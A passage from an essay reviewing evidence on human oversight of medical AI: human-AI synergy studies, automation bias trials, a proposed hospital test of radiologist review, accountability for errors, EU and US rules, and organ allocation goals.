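| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
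| The better of the two, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average there was plenty of augmentation but no synergy. Synergy did appear where people were better at the task than the AI.

In one set of experiments, the design and the AI's accuracy stayed the same while the task changed. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. The ratio to beat was 2.7 in both tasks. With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

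Explanations of the AI's answer made no significant difference on average, and neither did showing people how confident it was.

The overall figure of −0.23 is probably a little too pessimistic, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. It also averages over very different results. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, so the analysis has little bearing on deferral. The finding about relative skill is more useful than the average. AI has improved a lot since mid-2023, so more tasks now fall into the group where adding a person tended to make results worse.

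### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and argue that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session. They had no practice and no outcome feedback, meaning they weren't told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the papers had conditions with feedback.

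Synergy averaged −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. Synergy then averaged $g=-0.31$ without feedback (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11) and $g=+0.30$ with it (−0.18 to 0.48).

This would make sense if an explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right. A person who then learns the outcome can start to recognise which explanations tend to accompany errors. In three studies with case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

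But the gain with explanations and feedback rests on 24 results, and none of the experiments varied only the feedback. Researchers may, for example, have given feedback mainly in tasks that people find easier to learn. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Their reply weakens the case that people and AI generally combine badly, but it doesn't yet show that feedback would make them work better together.

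Feedback would also be harder to give in hospitals than in laboratories. A radiologist may not learn about a missed tumour for years, if ever. Even prompt outcomes can mislead. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses, and then judged the drug to be more effective for them. A doctor who treats one group more often will also see more recoveries after treatment in that group, which can seem to confirm the label. It may therefore be better to tell doctors how often the AI has been wrong on similar patients than to leave them to infer this from individual outcomes.

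### How radiologists use a probability

*Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, a working paper by Alex Moehring of Purdue University and his co-authors, describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI had learned from roughly 250,000 X-rays and was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, but showing them its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average (interview with Moehring in Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*).

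The average combined two opposite effects. The AI made the radiologists more accurate when it was confident, especially that a disease was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Moehring attributes this to two mistakes. People give the AI's assessment too little weight, which is called "AI neglect", and they treat it as evidence separate from their own assessment, even though both are based on the same X-ray.

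The second mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, which changes the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. The AI also gives 25%, based only on the same shadow. This tells her nothing new, so her estimate should stay at 25%. If she treats the AI's figure as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by three again and gets 9 to 9, or 50%.

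A confident AI does less damage. If it gives a probability of 1% and is usually right when it does, the person will adjust her estimate in the right direction, even if not far enough.

In a second experiment, fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Moehring attributes this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own evidence about right and undervalued the AI's. Training that corrects one group's mistake could therefore fail to correct the other's.

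He also suggests training the AI to focus on information the person isn't already using. Such an AI might be less accurate alone but more useful to the person, which is another reason to measure how well the two perform together.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence is reason to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest figures from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

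| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

Training in using AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the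 others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

These figures compare how doctors performed with wrong advice and with right advice. A doctor who ignored every wrong recommendation would still score lower than a colleague who received right ones, because she would have had no help. The gap therefore reflects the loss of useful advice as well as automation bias. To separate the two effects, the studies would have needed a group that received no advice. Both studies also included far more errors than a hospital would accept from a product. This could exaggerate the total harm or, if the errors made people suspicious, understate how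 readily they accept a rare one.

### Warnings about the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy for automation bias on 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from other families.

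The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, though the true gain could be quite small.

It isn't clear that the warnings worked by making physicians more careful. A red light from three other models is a second opinion on the case, and it would help even someone who followed it blindly. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one mattered. The researchers had written errors into ChatGPT's advice, and other models may detect such errors easily. When a model makes its own mistake, the others may well share it, and the light would be green. A better test would use mistakes that the model made itself.

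If the ratings are reliable, software could also withhold the badly rated advice instead of showing it to a doctor with a warning.

### Who should go first

Another common proposal is to have the doctor reach her own conclusion before she sees the AI's, which is supposed to stop her from anchoring on it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Two trials in 2026 tested it, and neither found that it helped.

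In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in their diagnoses, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. After this result, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) thought a better way for doctors and the model to work together might help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, they instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own diagnoses with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both.

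Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In one group the AI gave its opinion first, and in the other the doctor did.

| Who diagnosed the cases | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors first, then the AI | 82% |
| The AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

Both arrangements produced augmentation but not synergy. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. However, the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. The 75% comes from the answers the doctor-first group gave before seeing the AI's, so some of their later gain may come from a second look at the case.

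Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's diagnoses could anchor the AI's. When the doctor had already entered her three diagnoses, the list that the AI was supposed to produce independently included all of them in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who sees the AI agree with her will reasonably become more confident, but here the AI was partly repeating her own answer. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion has to keep the doctor's answer out of the AI's input.

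The second trial tested whether doctors would notice an AI malfunctioning. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. All of them read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but in the trial it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound.

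Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them answered before seeing the AI's advice, and their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so harder recordings can't explain the drop.

In the first block, the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, but participants who saw its advice were right 81% of the time. They must have rejected at least 9.5% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any of its wrong ones. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, and participants contradicted it 58% of the time. Those who formed their own view first contradicted it only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

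Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. They lost confidence in their own judgement at least as quickly as they lost trust in the AI. Some may have concluded that they, rather than the AI, were getting worse.

In this laboratory task, the AI failed much more suddenly than most hospitals will see, and participants couldn't examine the patient. But they also had fewer distractions than doctors on a ward. Independent judgement may still be worth requiring for other reasons, such as keeping skills in practice, but the evidence that it protects against a failing AI is now rather weak. Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving hospitals and developers more of the job of detecting failures, because they can monitor patterns across many patients. That seems right, since a fall from 90% to 60% is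 much easier to spot in a thousand cases with known outcomes than in ten.

### Physicians and AI working separately

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, that tested generalist physicians and the company's system MAI-DxO separately. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

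Those gaps are far larger than the one in Everett and colleagues' trial. They don't show what a physician would add to the system, because that requires the third measurement. To improve on the system in the hard cases, she would need to correct its errors at about five times the rate at which she changed its right answers to wrong ones. That is a lot to expect of someone who solves about a third of such cases alone. The pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found also suggests that the combination would do worse than the system alone. A physician would be most likely to help if she intervened rarely and for good reason.

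A simulated case also supplies findings on request. With a real patient, somebody has to notice the confusion or feel the rigid abdomen before any system can use those findings. A physician who is poor at judging the system's diagnosis could still be essential for collecting the evidence behind it.

### Tools that doctors stop using

An AI tool can help only if people use it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested a stethoscope that takes a 15-second recording and uses AI to look for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and valve disease. The researchers randomly assigned 96 UK general practices to receive the stethoscope and 109 to carry on as usual.

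After a year, practices with the stethoscope diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other practices, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02. StatsChat (2026) points out that this interval allows for an increase of at most 2%.

The trial first attracted attention for a very different figure. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. But doctors chose whom to examine, and they probably used the stethoscope mostly on patients whose hearts already worried them, many of whom would have been diagnosed anyway. Comparing all the practices as originally assigned avoids this problem.

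That comparison also rightly includes non-use in the result. Staff recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so they used the device on fewer than 2% of patients. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it rarely. Pillay reports in *The algorithm is not enough* that five practices made 34% of the recordings. In Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*, Kelshiker blames the low use on extra steps in routine care and poor integration with electronic health records. Two thirds of the patients the device flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it, which creates further work.

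The trial found that buying the stethoscopes for these practices didn't lead to more diagnoses, which a health service would want to know before buying more. This result doesn't show that the algorithms are bad.

### Loss of skill and missing follow-up

Doctors who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres started using AI to help find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or in doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The result is still worrying because the doctors were experienced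 and the AI had been in use for only a few months.

Skill loss can make an AI look more useful than it is. Suppose the radiologist's unaided accuracy drops from 80% to 74% over two years, while her accuracy with the AI stays at 86%. Measured augmentation doubles from 6 points to 12, but her patients are no better off, and they are worse off whenever the software is down. The hospital should measure her unaided accuracy before it introduces the AI and keep that figure for later comparison.

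Few organisations collect this kind of evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the United States to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and 47.4% did not evaluate its accuracy. These figures cover checks on the AI itself, and presumably fewer hospitals check whether the reviewing doctor catches its errors.

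### A test that a hospital could run

The hospital could start with 2,000 archived scans for which it knows the outcome, and run the test like this:

1. It first decides how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm, and how much the radiologist would have to improve the results to be worth her time.
2. The AI reads every scan alone. The hospital can later repeat this on new patients by logging the AI's output without showing it to staff, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls silent deployment.
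3. Several radiologists read the scans. Each reads half of her share alone and half with the AI, and a colleague reads the same scans the other way round. Every scan then has one reading of each kind, and nobody sees the same scan twice.
4. The team adds another 60 scans on which it has replaced the AI's output with a wrong answer. Most should copy mistakes that the AI really makes. Some should come in a row, to imitate a malfunction.
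5. A random half of the radiologists learn the right answer after each scan. The team compares the two halves on the later scans, once people have had time to learn.
6. The software records the time taken and every override, and whether the override corrected an error or spoiled a right answer.

The planted errors need a separate analysis because they make the AI look less accurate than it is. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) also proposes planting errors as a routine check on reviewers. With live patients, the software would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it.

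Here is one possible result, counting all errors equally to keep it simple:

| | Right answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 1,700 (85%) |
| AI alone | 1,840 (92%) |
| Radiologists with the AI | 1,836 (91.8%) |

A trial without the AI-alone reading would show an improvement of nearly seven points, which would seem to support using the combination. But the radiologists corrected 30 of the AI's 160 errors and changed 34 of its right answers to wrong ones, so the combination made four more errors than the AI alone. The override rate of 3.2% would not have revealed this, because it would be the same if all 64 overrides had been corrections.

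The radiologists' contribution is −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.0 to +0.6. Allowing for differences between individual radiologists would widen the interval somewhat. If the hospital decided in advance that review must add at least one point to be worthwhile, this interval rules out a large enough gain, and the hospital has no reason based on accuracy to keep a person on every scan. With an interval from −0.5 to +1.5, the hospital would need more scans before deciding. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many scans.

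Before removing the radiologists, the hospital should check that the result also holds for those who received feedback, and that the errors the radiologists corrected weren't much more serious than the ones they introduced. It should also look for a recognisable group of scans on which the radiologists did help, since it could keep sending them those scans.

If the radiologists caught only 12 of the 60 planted errors, they provided little protection against a malfunction, but removing them wouldn't provide any. Before removing them, the hospital would need automatic monitoring and regular audits of random cases. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by a scholar named Price, who wants developers to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to spot-check it once it is on the market.

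The test could also show that the AI makes results worse. In the later blocks of the heart-sound trial, participants with the AI did worse than unaided participants. A hospital that gets this result should switch the AI off until it is repaired.

The hospital's decision holds only for that version of the software. At 92% accuracy, the radiologists improve the result only if the share of the software's errors they correct is more than 11.5 times the share of its right answers they spoil. If an update raises accuracy to 96%, the ratio has to be more than 24, so a reviewer who helped before may no longer be worth keeping.

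## Deciding who answers for the outcome

In the test at the invented hospital, the AI made four fewer errors per 2,000 scans when it worked without the radiologists. Many doctors would still object to sending out its reports unsigned. They would say that if a report is wrong and a patient dies, somebody has to answer for it, and software can't.

A family that wants someone to answer for an error may be asking for an explanation, compensation, a penalty for whoever was careless, or a change that prevents the next error. The doctor who made the decision is usually the best person to explain it. But the hospital or its insurer is better able to pay, and the developer is better able to correct the model for every patient. So even if somebody must answer, it doesn't follow that a doctor must, or that a doctor has to look at every case. That takes a further argument about incentives, patients'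 rights or the nature of medical decisions.

### Incentives and the right to a human decision

A radiologist who could lose her licence over a missed tumour may check scans more carefully than one who couldn't. Researchers can test this by measuring whether she corrects more of the AI's errors. Laboratory studies may miss the effect because nobody in them gets hurt or sued, but a trial with real patients would include it.

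The little evidence available is discouraging. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, though, and experienced doctors might have noticed more.

Fear of blame can also push a doctor towards the wrong decision. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool flags as probably cancer. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify her decision in writing, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. The threat of a lawsuit gives her a reason to protect herself by following the tool, even if overriding it would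 be better for the patient.

The argument from patients' rights doesn't depend on results. A patient may want a decision from someone who can listen, explain the reasons and change their mind. The American College of Physicians holds that AI can't be accountable to patients or come to understand their values over time, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). The college also cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI in their care.

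A patient who has a right to have a doctor decide her case can choose not to use it. If she would rather have the AI's answer tonight than a doctor's in three weeks, a rule that every case must wait for a doctor doesn't serve her. The right supports letting patients ask for a doctor, which takes far less of doctors' time than having them decide every case.

### Weighing risks for one patient

The best argument for a responsible doctor concerns decisions with no single correct answer. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School made this argument in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they are concerned about what happens after the diagnosis, when someone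 has to choose which risks the patient should take.

Suppose an 84-year-old man has a tumour, and the treatment with the best average survival is an operation followed by weeks in hospital. He looks after his wife at home and would rather accept a higher risk of dying than leave her. The trials behind the recommendation measured survival, which isn't his main goal, and may have included few people like him. Parsons and Rodman think that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine in such cases, and "someone must answer for that deviation". They expect a doctor who must answer for the result and will see the patient again to weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

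The accuracy comparison in the previous section can't refute this, because no archive contains the right answer for this man. Parsons and Rodman add that the doctor owns the decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in how it turns out, so just signing what the software proposes wouldn't count.

In its framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) accepts that some of the work doctors do today will pass to technology, other staff and patients themselves. Doctors would still balance competing risks in light of a patient's circumstances and goals, and step in when the technology fails that patient. The AMA therefore also wants training that preserves doctors' independent expertise. The strongest form of this argument is that tools will keep changing, so a patient needs somebody who remains responsible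 throughout and could still manage without the tools.

An opinion piece in *JAMA* the same month took the opposite view. In it, the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors argue that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including choosing treatments and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). Medical Economics reports that they also warn that keeping doctors in the loop could make outcomes worse, citing the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that performing a diagnostic test is only part of practising medicine.

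Both sides can be right about different kinds of work. Parsons and Rodman give a good reason to have a doctor talk to the 84-year-old before he chooses, but almost no reason to have a radiologist sign every normal scan, a task that has a right answer and doesn't involve weighing one patient's goals. Even for treatment decisions, their claim that having a stake improves a doctor's judgement needs testing, because the patient has to live with the outcome, while the doctor may mainly fear a complaint.

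### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can protect automated systems much as the front of a car protects its passengers by crumpling in a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest person gets blamed, even if she had little control over the system, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

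A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 both supports this idea and shows its limits. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

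A doctor can be in a similar position. Toro-Tobon argues that the "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the AMA's partner on the framework, acknowledges that doctors remain responsible even though they can't always see how a system fails. Checking can also take as long as doing the work. Ashoo points out that to verify an AI's summary of the evidence, a doctor has to confirm that the studies exist, that the AI interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient.

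In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. He argues that requiring it anyway creates a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and lets both agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

For example, suppose a system makes 10 harmful errors per 1,000 cases, and a regulator will accept at most 2. If the regulator assumes that a human reviewer catches 90% of the errors, only 1 remains and the system passes. If the reviewer actually catches 20%, as the radiologists did with the planted errors in the earlier example, 8 remain. The oversight requirement has then made patients less safe, because the regulator would have rejected the system if it had no reviewer.

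A reviewer who catches 20% of errors is still useful if she introduces few of her own, but the regulator has to count her as catching 20%. Another argument for keeping the doctor is that patients could otherwise have nobody to hold responsible. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), signed by 11 organisations, warns that some AI vendors reserve broad contractual protections, and that patients struggle to get the records they would need for a complaint. The signatories want oversight to be "substantive, not symbolic", with records of when doctors intervene or reject the AI's output.

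Those records would help, but a count of overrides doesn't show how many errors the doctor missed. Green's own remedy is better. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, with public review before adoption.

### What European law requires

The EU has two main rules on this. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

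- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The developer must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

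Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control. The article doesn't settle who pays when oversight fails.

Much will depend on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector can confirm that the software has an override button and that staff have attended a course on automation bias. But trained doctors in the trials described earlier still followed wrong advice, so only an experiment would answer Green's objection.

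These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them from August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the first date is for stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring and education, and the second is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's tumour software.

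Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, lets people refuse a decision made "solely" by a computer if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR*). The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A fully automated decision can use sensitive data, which includes health data, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards.

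Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but having a doctor sign whatever the software produces may not take a hospital's decisions outside it. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a token gesture isn't enough and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

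### What US medical boards require

US state medical boards license and discipline doctors. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy from their national federation (FSMB), makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. A doctor should be able to give her reasons for following an AI's recommendation and should record why if she departs from it. Following a recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. She also has to check any medical records that AI writes for her.

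If the model is too complex to explain, the federation still expects her to offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output, which she may be unable to do. Ashoo notes that a model's explanation of its own answer is more generated text and may not describe how it reached that answer. She can more honestly explain why the recommendation suits the patient.

The boards can suspend a doctor's medical licence but have no authority over software or its developers, which partly explains why the policy places so much responsibility on doctors. The policy also calls on hospitals to give doctors performance reports and review their tools regularly, and on developers to make tools that boards can audit.

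In 2026, that gap became more important because states began to let AI do work that had required a licensed professional. Utah waived its laws so that the chatbot Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The chatbot asks about the patient's medical history, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and either renews it or passes the patient to a doctor. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that doctors reviewed every renewal in the first phase, and that in July the company expected to switch to full automation soon. Members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt, and the board's head said they had learned of the programme from the news. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

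In October, Utah went further and authorised an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for mild to moderate acne in a one-year programme. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case, although the headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes the prescribing as being without direct human oversight.

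A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would let states license companies to treat patients through AI, without a human involved in each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that a company would first get a provisional licence for two years. The company would keep the licence only if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. The American Medical Association explains in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* why it opposes licensing AI as a physician.

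One advantage of the bill over the boards' 2024 policy is that it would make the company that controls the model responsible. This at least partly meets the demand that somebody answer for the outcome, without requiring a doctor. The bill's weakness is that if the state doesn't decide within 90 days, the company automatically gets the provisional licence on its own sworn statement.

In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a group to study AI that works with little or no supervision by a doctor (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). In December, it called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI tools that diagnose patients or renew prescriptions (Landi, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, 2026). The state boards would still have to adopt its recommendations.

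### A doctor who signs 200 reports a day

It is fair to hold a person responsible for an error if she had a real chance to prevent it and knew that preventing it was her job. Suppose a hospital's AI drafts reports on scans, and one radiologist signs 200 of these reports a day.

| What she needs | What it means for 200 reports a day |
|---|---|
| Time | An eight-hour day with no breaks gives her 2.4 minutes per report |
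| Information | She sees the scan and the patient's history as well as the draft, and knows which errors the AI tends to make |
| Ability | A test with planted errors shows that she can find them at this pace |
| Authority | She can reject a draft or stop using the software without a penalty for falling behind |
| A clear role | She and the hospital have agreed whether her signature means that she read the scan or only the text |

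A hospital reviewer who must sign 200 machine-drafted reports a day does not have time to check them properly if each check takes five minutes, because the checks would take 16 hours and 40 minutes. Suppose 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, which is four a day. If she would catch three of them with five minutes per report but only one at her actual pace, she signs three faulty reports a day, or 660 in a working year of 220 days. The hospital can predict roughly how many faulty reports she will sign, though not which ones. It chose the pace, which accounts for two of the three errors she misses each day, so it should answer for most of them. The developer should answer for defects that it knew about or should have found.

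She would still be responsible for some errors. For example, she needs only seconds to notice that a draft describes a healthy left kidney when, according to the first line of the patient's history, surgeons removed it. Her responsibility would be greater if she set the pace herself because she earns a fee for each report, and smaller if she had warned her managers in writing. It matters little that she could have refused if she would have lost her job for doing so.

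A medical board that followed the 2024 policy might still hold her accountable for all 200, because she has a duty to review what the AI writes. So she has good reason to insist on a different arrangement before she signs anything.

If every report needs a doctor's signature, the hospital needs more doctors. At five minutes per report and 400 minutes of reading a day, 200 daily reports require two and a half radiologists. If the law allows unsigned reports and the AI has passed the tests described earlier, the radiologist could instead spend just under six hours reading the 60 scans on which she is most likely to help, plus a random 10 of the other 140. The hospital would send out the remaining 130 reports marked as automated, with itself named as responsible and a way for patients to ask for a doctor's reading.

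The software should record how long the radiologist had each scan open, what the AI proposed and what she changed. If a tumour is missed, investigators could then find out whether she skipped a scan she had time to read or didn't have time to read it.

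## Deciding when society, and not one expert, should set the goals

When a radiologist corrects a scan reading, the patient, the hospital and the developer all want the reading to be accurate. They may argue about who should pay for an error, but they agree on what counts as one, because whether a tumour is present is a question of fact.

Some medical software has no such shared aim. When a donated kidney becomes available in the United States, a program ranks the people waiting for one. Moving one patient up the list moves another down. A doctor can check the program's facts about each patient, but her training gives her no special authority to decide whether the kidney should go to a young person who would live longest with it or to an older person who has waited longest.

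Rahwan proposed society-in-the-loop for systems of this kind, first online in August 2016 and then in a more developed journal version a year later. He argues that an expert in the loop serves goals nobody disputes, such as landing a plane safely. When a system affects many groups with opposing interests, society must first decide which values the system may trade against each other and how to distribute the benefits and burdens.

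### What a doctor can settle about a kidney

OPTN, the national network that runs organ allocation, describes a planned scoring rule for kidneys in its *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*. The rule scores patients on attributes, which are the facts about a patient that count. A rating scale determines how much preference a patient gets for each attribute, and weights determine how much each attribute matters overall.

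Here is an invented rule with only two attributes. $G$ is the number of years of life the patient would gain from the kidney, $W$ is the number of years she has waited, and $w$ is the weight on years gained:

$$S=w\,\frac{G}{20}+(1-w)\,\frac{W}{10}$$

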